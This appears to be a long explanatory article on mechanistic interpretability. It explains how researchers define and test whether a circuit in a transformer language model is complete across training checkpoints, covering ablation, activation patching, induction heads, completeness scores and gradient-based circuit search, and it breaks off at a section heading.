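# Measuring when a circuit in a language model is complete across training checkpoints

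## Circuits, checkpoints and the question of completeness

A circuit is a small subgraph of a neural network's components that accounts for the network's behaviour on one task, such as continuing a repeated phrase or picking the right name to end a sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Most researchers look for circuits in a finished model, but some also look in its checkpoints, the copies of its weights saved at intervals during training, to learn when a circuit forms and whether it stays the same afterwards.

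One reason to study a circuit across checkpoints is that it may not last. Developers often keep training a model after researchers have analysed it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removing a component from the final model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint. A researcher who wants to claim more, such as that a circuit was complete after one percent of training, has to define "complete". The word has four meanings here, and a circuit can satisfy each at a different time.

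### The parts of a transformer

The dominant design for language models is the transformer. It reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. For every token position it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and it revises these vectors layer by layer. Researchers call this running state the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP block, and both add their output to the stream. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the stream after layer ℓ is

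h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) is the output of the attention module and m(ℓ) the output of the MLP block. At any depth, then, the stream is the sum of the initial token vectors and everything that earlier components have written.

An attention module consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, scores how well the query matches each key, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values", and writes the result into the stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately, and researchers often find that MLP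 blocks retrieve stored facts.

Because the stream is a sum, a head in layer 9 can still use what a head in layer 2 added to it. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output can feed a later component. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and define a circuit as the smallest subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task. A subgraph is faithful if the model keeps that behaviour when they corrupt everything outside the subgraph. Such circuits often contain less than 5 percent of a model's edges.

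### Ablation and patching

A head's attention weights show which tokens it attends to, but not whether the model depends on the head. Researchers test this by ablation, which means overwriting a component's output while the model runs and measuring how the prediction changes. The simplest form replaces the output with zeros. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers zeroed every induction head (explained below) in models that had learned to predict synthetic token sequences. Predictions fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and got much worse in the 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm, so the loss of that many heads does not by itself explain the drop.

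Zero ablation replaces a component's output with an arbitrary value. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, warn that this value may never have occurred in training, so performance may fall because later layers receive unusual input rather than because a useful function was removed. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which is closer to normal but can still mislead. If a component's outputs are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the centre, a value the component never produces.

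A third method borrows the replacement from a second, corrupted input. The standard illustration is the indirect object identification task, or IOI. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The corrupted version reads "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", for which the right answer is "John". The procedure takes three runs:

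1. Run the model on the original sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary", measured as the score (logit) for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and store every component's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give one component its stored output from the corrupted run.

If the preference for "Mary" shrinks in the last run, the component was carrying information about who gave the drink. Researchers call this method activation patching. They can also do the reverse, patching an original output into the corrupted run to test how far one component can restore the right answer. Rai and colleagues explain that the first direction is used to find components that the behaviour needs, while the reverse is used to find components that are enough to restore some of it.

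The replacement now comes from real text, but it removes only what differs between the two sentences. Both sentences repeat a name, so a head that detected only the repetition would write much the same thing in both runs, and patching it would change little. The choice of replacement therefore partly determines whether a component seems to matter, and whether a circuit is judged to have left one out.

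### Induction heads and their neighbours

Researchers have followed the induction circuit through training more closely than any other. After a sequence A B … A, it predicts B. For example, if a model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", the circuit predicts "urs" after the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction.

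1. At the position of "urs", a previous-token head attends one step back, to "D", and writes into the stream the information that "D" came just before.
2. At the final "D", an induction head in a later layer searches for a position that carries the mark "preceded by D". It finds "urs" and attends to it.
3. The induction head copies "urs" into the stream at the final position, which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

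*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the work needs two layers because the token to be copied and the second "D" share no information at the start. The previous-token head links them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, accordingly found no induction heads in one-layer models. They identify the heads by testing a model on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases don't help. In their models, induction heads formed abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and over the same period the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

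A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token, so at the final "D" it looks at the first "D", one place to the left of where the induction head looks. The two-head account by Olsson and colleagues does not include such a head. But *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports one in OLMoE 1B-7B. Removing it lowers accuracy on induction, although the head never shows the induction pattern itself. For now, the case for counting duplicate-token heads as part of the induction circuit rests on this result, which comes from a single-author preprint and a single training run.

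The last type is the attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the first token regardless of the text. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds no match must still attend to something. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes induction heads that often fall back on the first token when the current token has not occurred before, whereas a sink does so all the time. Xu counts a head as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30 times the attention that a uniform spread would. By this measure, sinks make up 58 percent of heads in the finished Pythia 1B, 81 percent in OLMo 1B and 76 percent in OLMoE 1B-7B. A head that once performed induction can later become a sink.

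### The public checkpoint series

Researchers can follow a circuit through training only if developers publish checkpoints from before the model was finished. The series they use most is Pythia, which Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this purpose. It has 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. All models trained on the same version saw the same data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one of the untrained weights, ten at steps that double from 1 to 512, and 143 at every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step covers 2,097,152 tokens, so the full run covers about 300 billion.

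OLMo and OLMoE are two other families with public checkpoints. The OLMo model in Xu's study has about a billion parameters and the same general design as Pythia. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. It divides each MLP block into 64 "experts" and sends each token through eight of them, so only about one billion of its seven billion parameters are active for each token. Both models trained for far longer than Pythia, but their first public checkpoints come later in training.

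| Model | First public checkpoint after training begins | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 2 million tokens | about 300 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | about 2 billion tokens | about 3,050 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | about 20 billion tokens | about 5,120 billion tokens |

These starting points limit what anyone can learn about how circuits form. If induction heads form in these models at about the same time as in the models Olsson and colleagues studied, OLMo's first checkpoint comes just before they form and OLMoE's comes well after. Pythia has 154 checkpoints, but few of them cover this period. They are dense in the first billion tokens, but after step 512 they come only every 2.1 billion tokens, and only one, at step 2,000, falls between 2.5 and 5 billion. A head first seen at one checkpoint may therefore have formed at any time since the previous one.

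### Four meanings of "complete"

A researcher who calls a circuit complete after tracing it through one of these series may mean that the model now performs the task, that every component of the final circuit (the one found at the last checkpoint) has appeared, that the set of components no longer changes with further training (stable membership), or that the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses for the task at that checkpoint. "Completeness", used alone, has the last meaning, and Tigges and colleagues use it this way when they write that no definitive method of verifying it exists.

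These conditions can differ widely, as an invented model with five heads shows. The researcher lists heads by their attention pattern, and an all-knowing observer separately records which heads causally contribute to the task.

| Tokens seen | Heads on the researcher's list | Heads doing causal work | What has just become true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | none | nothing yet; the model fails the task |
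| 5 billion | 1, 4 | 1, 4, 5 | the task works |
| 20 billion | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | all final components have appeared |
| 60 billion | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | the list has stopped changing |
| 100 billion | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | nothing causal is missing |
| 300 billion (end) | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | no further change |

At 5 billion tokens, heads 1, 4 and 5 are enough for the task, though heads 4 and 5 later stop contributing. By 20 billion, heads 2 and 3 have joined, so the list contains the whole final circuit, along with head 4, which leaves by 60 billion. Head 5 contributes from early on but never shows the pattern that would put it on the list, so the list is missing a contributing head until head 5 stops contributing at 100 billion. At 1 billion tokens, the empty list omits nothing, but only in a trivial sense, because no head has a causal effect on the task yet. Tigges and colleagues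 make a related point about real models, that circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful.

Stable membership is the only one of the four conditions that guarantees another. If the list does not change from some checkpoint to the last one, it already matches the final circuit, so every final component is present. But every final component can be present while the list is still changing, as with head 4 at 20 billion tokens. Xu found similar heads in real models, which were strong induction heads early in training but later lost the pattern, and warns that finding 100 percent of the final heads "should not be confused with circuit completion".

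The conditions also call for different evidence. A researcher could in principle determine from one checkpoint, while training is still under way, whether the model can perform the task and whether anything causal is missing. She has to look back from the end of training to determine whether all the final components have appeared and whether the list has stopped changing. Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework for evaluating interpretability claims, which treats completeness (how much of a behaviour the identified components account for) and stability (which includes consistency between checkpoints) as separate dimensions with separate tests.

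Judging completeness from the final checkpoint also has a weakness, because it treats the final list of components as the standard. If head 5 had kept working until the last checkpoint, the researcher would have found every component on her final list, and that list would have stayed the same for 240 billion tokens, but the circuit would have lacked a working part throughout. The duplicate-token head that Xu found in OLMoE may be a real example of such a missing part. It still affects induction at the final checkpoint, but a test for the induction pattern alone doesn't identify it.

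## What completeness means at a single checkpoint

Completeness is hard to test even at one checkpoint, because a researcher has to look for parts she has not found.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, while tracing the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They had found three heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence, which they call name movers. When they knocked out all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit, which brought it to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

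### Removing the same heads from the circuit and the model

The definition of completeness that Wang and colleagues propose is meant to catch such backups. Let F(X) be the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when only the heads in X work normally. Every other head outputs its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. Write M for all the model's heads and C for the circuit. C is complete if the incompleteness score

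|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small for every subset K of C, where "\ K" means "with the heads in K removed". The circuit has to match the intact model, and it also has to match the model after both lose the same heads.

When K is empty, the score is the gap between the circuit and the intact model, which is how Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness. The other subsets can reveal backups. Suppose a model has two separate paths, P1 and P2, each sufficient to produce a logit difference of 3, and a researcher's circuit includes only P1.

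| Heads removed (K) | Circuit listing only P1 | Full model | Incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| P1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, and she detects P2 only when she removes P1. If the circuit includes both paths, it matches the model whatever she removes, and the score stays at 0.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random. They removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. They also ran a greedy search, which built K one head at a time and chose each head to maximize the score.

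The intact model's logit difference was 3.56, and the circuit's was 0.46 lower. Random subsets and whole classes of heads had small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete, but the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the intact model's logit difference. These subsets mixed heads of different classes (one contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head), so Wang and colleagues could not tell from them what the circuit lacked.

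Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups and without two "negative" heads that push against the right name. On its own, it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the small circuit, the model performed much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. The greedy search gave both circuits similarly large scores. Sampling can therefore prove a circuit incomplete, but a low score may only mean that the search missed the subset that matters. The test also covers only attention heads, since they left every MLP block working.

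### Removing the whole circuit

Many researchers now use a cheaper definition, under which a circuit is complete if the model can no longer do the task once they remove it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, adopt this definition because too small a sample of subsets can make the stricter test unreliable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives it as a formula:

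(m(M \ C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m measures performance on the task and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A perfect circuit scores 0, because removing it does as much damage as removing everything. Other work reverses the scale. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers removed 75 circuits from Pythia models, and accuracy fell to 0.0 percent in 69 cases. The other six circuits left an accuracy of 0.44 percent and had a completeness of 0.998, where 1 is the best score.

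In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the removal test covers only the case where K is the whole circuit. A list can therefore pass it and still fail the stricter test. The invented models below have a logit difference of 3 when they can do the task and 0 when they cannot.

| The model works if it has | Heads listed | List alone | Model without the list | Highest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
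| A1 or A2 | A1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A1 or A2 | A1, A2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A1 and A2 | A1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B, and either A1 or A2 | A1, B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the model needs both A1 and A2, a list with only A1 passes the removal test, because removing one necessary head is enough to stop the task. A faithfulness test would catch this, since A1 alone can't perform the task. The error in the last row is harder to detect. The list of A1 and B is perfectly faithful, and removing it stops the task because A2 can't work without B. The researcher would find that A2 is missing only by removing A1 and leaving B in place. The IOI circuit may have this structure. Chen and colleagues found that backup name movers in GPT-2 small receive input from S-inhibition heads, which also direct the ordinary name movers away from the repeated name. Removing the S-inhibition heads along with the name movers would then disable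 the backups too.

In real models, a circuit with only a few components or edges can often pass the removal test. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's first MLP block, the model began to prefer the wrong name, so a "circuit" consisting of that block alone would pass. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the 20 highest-ranked circuit edges reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models tested, although the circuits that could do the task on their own were often much larger. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares circuits found by several methods. They differed in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour, but removing them did similar damage.

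The removal test shows that the model depends on something in the list, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) treats it as a measure of necessity. The test can also reveal a backup path that works without any of the listed components, but it cannot show that the list contains everything the model uses.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

How researchers search for a circuit affects which parts they miss. Chen and colleagues explain this by treating connections as logic gates. In an AND gate, the receiving component needs all its inputs; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount. They built all three in a small transformer with two heads, A1 and A2, feeding one component. The table shows how each gate responds to the two directions of patching.

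| Gate | Clean run | Clean run with one head corrupted | Corrupted run | Corrupted run with one head restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

Corrupting either head in the clean run turns off the AND gate, so both heads look important. The OR gate still outputs 1 because the other head supplies the signal, so neither head looks important. Restoring either head in the corrupted run switches on the OR gate but not the AND gate, whose other input is still corrupted, so only the OR gate's heads look important. Both interventions change the output of an ADDER gate.

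Most search methods corrupt a clean run, and Chen and colleagues examined three of them. ACDC tests edges one by one and permanently deletes those that seem unimportant. At an OR gate, it deletes the first edge it tests, since removing it changes nothing, and then has to keep the second, so the edge that survives depends on the search order. EdgePruning learns a mask over all edges at once and also keeps one edge of the pair, depending on how the mask is initialized. EAP finds neither edge because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges remain in place.

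Searching for a small circuit adds to the problem. By their analysis, the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate, so a researcher who prefers the smallest faithful circuit will tend to discard backups. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER edge but only one edge from each AND gate.

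To fix this, they run both interventions and combine the results. For ACDC and EAP they add the two effects of each edge, and for EdgePruning they average the two masks. Comparing the two results also sorts the edges by gate type: edges that matter only when corrupted belong to AND gates, edges that matter only when restored belong to OR gates, and edges that matter both ways belong to ADDER gates. The sorting is reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of edges. If one returns many more, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group.

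Chen and colleagues tested the combined method in GPT-2 small on IOI and two other tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. At equal size, removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged performance more than removing one found by corruption alone, and the difference was largest for EAP. They also ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. The table shows how many more edges, on average, pairs of IOI circuits disagreed on when they were found by corruption alone than when they were found by the combined method.

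| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

These differences are consistent with the idea that ACDC and EdgePruning choose arbitrarily between interchangeable edges. If so, two runs on identical weights can return different circuits, and a researcher comparing checkpoints could mistake the difference for a change in the model. But agreement between runs is poor evidence of completeness, because EAP varied least even though, by the same analysis, it misses OR gates altogether. The combined method improved faithfulness little except with EAP, and Chen and colleagues describe its value so far as largely theoretical.

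The gates seem to reflect the functions of the heads they join. In the IOI circuits that ACDC found, OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates joined heads with different functions. For example, one induction head needed input from both a previous-token head and a duplicate-token head. This gives some independent support for including duplicate-token heads in the induction circuit, which Xu's result in OLMoE also suggests, but the support is indirect because the task here was IOI.

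### Circuits that outperform the model

Removing heads can also improve performance, so a circuit can score higher than the whole model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports such a case in Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 1,152 attention heads. The model reads a dozen sentences with invented labels, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and has to label a new sentence. Gao and Gao measure the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. A margin of 1 nat means the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one.

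They kept the heads on their list and replaced every other head's output with its output on a different prompt that used the same two labels, but only at the position where the model gives its answer. The margins below follow from the changes they report.

| Heads kept | Margin, symbol labels (such as "foo") | Margin, rare-word labels (such as "zorp") |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| none | −0.14 | 0.19 |
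| 79 listed heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 listed heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

Gao and Gao summarise the 79-head result as about 60 percent of the intact margin. Their figures are 49 percent for symbol labels and 59 percent for rare words. These rise to 60 and 77 percent when they replace the other heads' outputs with averages. They then added 110 heads that matter when the labels are ordinary words such as "animal" and "food". All 189 heads together gave more than twice the intact margin for both kinds of invented label.

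They conclude that the circuit is complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the leftover heads there no longer lowers the margin. But removing them raises the margin, by 0.40 nats for symbol labels and 0.99 for rare words in layers 20 to 27, so the list still omits heads that push against the right answer. With K empty, the 189 heads have an incompleteness score of 0.89 nats for symbol labels and 1.26 for rare words, compared with 0.69 and 0.95 for an empty list. On this measure the 189 heads are further from the intact model than an empty list is, although they clearly better explain how the model finds the right label. A margin above the full model's means that the list contains enough heads to do the task but omits others that affect the answer.

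Whether the omission matters depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Gao and Gao identified 24 heads that counteract the model's tendency to repeat the most recent label. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats but left the model biased towards whichever label came last. A researcher studying how the model retrieves a label might leave such heads out, but would need them to explain the model's answers. The IOI circuit contains similar heads. When Wang and colleagues removed its two negative heads, the circuit's logit difference rose from 3.10 to 4.07, above the model's 3.56. If a circuit omits both helpful and opposing heads, the errors can also cancel, which may be why the 13-head circuit came so close to the model.

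The removal test does not detect missing brakes, because they have little left to oppose once the circuit is gone. Gao and Gao applied the test to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Removing the 189 heads lowered the margin by 0.61 nats for symbol labels and 1.00 for rare words, almost exactly as much as removing every head. A separate backup path that does the task without any of those heads is therefore unlikely. A backup that depends on some of them could still exist, as in the model that needs B and either A1 or A2. Gao and Gao extended their list by screening heads one at a time, which would tend to miss such a backup.

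The choice of replacement outputs can also raise a circuit's score above the intact model's. In an earlier version of the test, the 79 heads scored 0.49 nats above the intact model on symbol labels. The replacement outputs came from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so they still carried information about the right answer. With matched labels, the score fell to 0.28 nats below the intact model. The replacements affected only the answer position, so even a perfect score would not show whether the list includes every head that prepares the labels at earlier positions.

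### Testing completeness across checkpoints

The strict test takes a lot of compute even for one set of weights. Suppose a researcher runs the greedy search of Wang and colleagues ten times, adding seven heads in each search and trying ten candidates for each addition. She has to remove each of the resulting 700 subsets from both the circuit and the model, which takes 1,400 evaluations on the task's examples. Covering all 154 Pythia checkpoints takes about 216,000 evaluations for one model and one task. Even then, a change in the score between checkpoints could come from randomness in the search rather than a change in the model.

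Tigges and colleagues, who looked for circuits at every checkpoint in five sizes of Pythia, say that researchers seldom use the completeness test because it is complex and takes a lot of computation. They instead looked for the smallest circuits that achieve at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They are confident that circuits meeting this threshold capture most of the mechanisms involved, but acknowledge that it doesn't establish completeness. The analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests that backup components may be missing, since a circuit can be faithful without them and the search favors smaller circuits.

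A backup can also form after a researcher has tested the circuit. For example, a model at 20 billion tokens might perform induction with two heads: head 1, a previous-token head, and head 2, an induction head that uses head 1's output. Both are necessary, and the researcher lists both. By 100 billion tokens, head 3 has learned to do what head 2 does, also using head 1's output, while the weights of heads 1 and 2 are unchanged.

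| Heads removed | Circuit (heads 1 and 2) | Model at 20 billion tokens | Model at 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| head 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| head 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| heads 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 20 billion tokens, the circuit matches the model in every row, so it is complete. At 100 billion, it is still perfectly faithful, and removing it still stops the model from doing the task. But removing head 2 alone now gives an incompleteness score of 3, so the circuit is no longer complete, even though neither of its heads has changed.

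## Finding the circuit again at every checkpoint

Circuits can change during training, so a researcher who follows one has to search for it again at each checkpoint. Testing every edge by patching is too slow. GPT-2 small, for example, has 32,491 edges, and each needs its own run of the model. Researchers instead use gradients to estimate all the patching effects at once, or look for heads with an attention pattern they already know.

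### Estimating every edge's effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), one of the search methods that Chen and colleagues examined, needs two forward runs and one backward pass. The model runs once on the clean sentence and once on the corrupted one. The backward pass then computes gradients, which measure how quickly the loss would change if a component's input changed slightly. The loss here is the task metric with its sign reversed, so a higher loss means worse performance. For an edge from component u to component v, EAP estimates the effect of corruption as

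(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(x),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted sentences, and ∇ᵥL(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v on the clean sentence x.

This assumes that the slope at the clean sentence holds all the way to the corrupted one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, point out that the assumption fails when the loss is flat at the clean sentence. The gradient is then zero, and so is the score, even if corrupting the edge would do real damage. Their alternative, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over m blends of the two sentences:

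score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m.

Here x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted sentences, because the words themselves can't be blended. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5.

Suppose a head outputs 1 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. The loss falls with a slope of −2 as the output rises from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat, so corrupting the head raises the loss by 1. EAP uses the slope at an output of 1, which is 0, so it gives the head a score of 0. EAP-IG averages the slopes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which are −2, −2, 0, 0 and 0. It multiplies the average, −0.8, by the change in output, −1, to get a score of 0.8.

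Blending the whole input may also help find the backup heads at an OR gate, which researchers miss when they corrupt one head at a time. EAP-IG weakens both of the gate's input heads together, so partway along the path the gate starts to depend on each of them. In a case this simple, both heads would get a score above zero.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG circuits at least as faithful as EAP circuits, although edge-by-edge patching sometimes beat both. A variant of EAP-IG blends the activations in each layer separately, which takes longer. Blending once at the input scored at least as well in ten of eleven comparisons in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that all these methods need a corrupted sentence that lines up with the clean one. This limits them to tasks where researchers can build such pairs.

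### The smallest circuit that keeps 80 percent

EAP-IG ranks edges but doesn't say how many belong to the circuit. Tigges and colleagues settle this with a binary search, which they repeat at each Pythia checkpoint:

1. Score every edge with EAP-IG.
2. Choose a size midway between one edge and 5 percent of the model's edges, and greedily fill a circuit of that size with the edges that have the highest absolute scores.
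3. Corrupt everything outside the circuit and measure performance on the task.
4. If the circuit keeps at least 80 percent of the model's performance, try a smaller size. Otherwise try a larger one.
5. Repeat until only one size is left.

In a model with as many edges as GPT-2 small, 5 percent is about 1,600 edges, and the search needs at most 11 tests.

The search works properly only if a larger circuit never does worse than a smaller one. That may not hold, because ranking by absolute score also includes edges that make the right answer less likely. If adding one of these edges lowers a circuit from 82 to 78 percent, the search may move on to larger sizes and miss the smaller circuit that passed.

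The 80 percent is also relative to the model's performance at the same checkpoint. If the model's logit difference is 4, a circuit has to reach 3.2, but early in training, when the model's might be 0.1, a circuit passes with 0.08. A difference that small may be just noise, which helps explain why Tigges and colleagues distrust circuits from checkpoints where the model performs poorly.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use a rule that also tests what happens when the circuit is removed. They study subject-verb agreement ("the keys to the cabinet *are*") in Pythia 1B and in ten Pythia 410M models trained from different random seeds. At each checkpoint they rank the individual neurons in the MLP blocks with a gradient method, then look for the smallest top-ranked group that scores at least 50 percent on both of these measures:

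necessity = (G − G_avg) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G is the model's preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference in log-probability. G_avg is the preference that remains after replacing the group's activations with averages. G_swap is the preference after giving the group its activations from the matching sentence whose subject has the opposite number ("the key to the cabinet"), and G_other is the preference on that sentence itself. A group therefore passes only if removing it breaks the task and it carries enough information about the subject's number to move the model's preference halfway towards the other verb form.

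The rule gives 42 neurons for Pythia 1B at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These sizes are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only groups whose size was a power of two and interpolated between them.

### Scoring heads for a known role

Attribution can show that a head matters without showing what it does, so Tigges and colleagues also score the heads in each circuit on tests for particular roles.

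| Role | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Previous-token head | average attention to the token one place back |
| Duplicate-token head | average attention to the same token in an earlier copy of a sequence |
| Induction head | average attention to the token that followed the earlier copy |
| Name mover | how often a name is among the top five predictions when the head attends only to that name |
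| Successor head | how often the head's weights favour the right successor ("Wednesday" after "Tuesday") over all other candidates |

The first three tests measure where a head attends, while the last two measure what it would output if it attended to the right token. A head can therefore pass the last two without attending to that token.

Tigges and colleagues traced the IOI circuit through training, counting a head only if it scored above 10 percent on the test for its role and ablating it lowered the logit difference. The ablation requirement excludes heads that have the right behaviour but don't help with the task. However, the role tests also exclude heads that help in ways the tests don't cover.

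To find when a role emerges, they add up its scores over all the heads in the circuit. This total can stay level while one head takes over from another, so it shows when the role appears but not whether the same heads keep performing it.

### The selectivity screen

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, skips attribution and checks every head in the model for the induction pattern. The test uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens. Each contains filler, a random pair A B, more filler and a second A. At the second A, Xu measures how much attention the head gives to B and computes

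selectivity = attention to the target / (1 / (T − k)),

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. With 256 tokens and one target, the baseline is 1/255, or about 0.4 percent. Xu uses three thresholds.

| Selectivity | What it decides | Attention needed, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times | which type a head belongs to | 12% |
| 50 times | membership in the induction circuit | 20% |
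| 100 times | membership in the previous-token circuit | 39% |

The formula doesn't fit all of Xu's results. Attention cannot exceed 100 percent, so selectivity on these sequences should never exceed 255, yet Xu reports 681 for an induction head in a GPT-2 model and almost 100 million for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B. The calculation probably divides by the average attention the head gives to the other positions, which can be close to zero. Xu also needed higher numerical precision at early checkpoints because the baseline became too small to represent, which would not happen with a fixed baseline of 1/255. If so, a head needs about 16 percent of its attention on the target to reach a selectivity of 50, so the induction threshold changes little.

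The screen tests each pattern separately because a head can have more than one. In Pythia 410M, head L11·H14 (layer 11, head 14, counting from zero) gives the first token 287 times the baseline attention and the induction target 124 times. A researcher who classified each head by its strongest pattern would label this one a sink, although Xu found that removing it alone halves the model's accuracy on induction.

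### How the threshold sets the number of heads

The 50-times threshold comes from Pythia 410M, where eleven heads pass it and removing them took accuracy on the induction sequences from 3.7 percent to zero. Xu applied the same threshold to three models with about a billion active parameters, then checked it in each model by trying various thresholds and removing all the heads above each one. The table gives the results for the finished Pythia 1B, with accuracy converted to the number of correct answers out of 2,000.

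| Heads removed | Number of heads | Accuracy | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4.05% | 81 |
| selectivity of at least 50 | 3 | 0.25% | 5 |
| selectivity of at least 30 | 6 | 0.05% | 1 |
| selectivity of at least 10 | 11 | 0% | 0 |

Xu concludes that the full causal circuit has six heads rather than three. But removing six heads instead of three changes the number of right answers by only four out of 2,000, and removing eleven instead of six changes it by one. Removing random heads also has unpredictable effects in this model. When Xu removed nine random sets of heads, each matched to the 11-head list in number and layer, accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 36 percent. The ablations support the claim that the three strongest heads account for most of the circuit's effect on accuracy, but they can't show whether the circuit has three, six or eleven heads.

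The results are clearer for the other two models. In OLMoE, thresholds of 30 and 50 select the same four heads, and removing them reduces accuracy to zero. In OLMo, removing the two heads above 100 leaves one right answer out of 2,000. A third head, L12·H8, narrowly passes the 50-times threshold, at 56. Because removing the first two heads already eliminates nearly all accuracy, the test can't show whether the third contributes.

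Lowering the threshold might not capture the rest of the mechanism, because the screen detects only one attention pattern. When Xu removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, accuracy also fell to zero, and none of those heads was among the three on the induction list. The list therefore includes the heads that find and copy the answer but omits heads that prepare the information those heads use.

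### Is the noise level the same throughout training?

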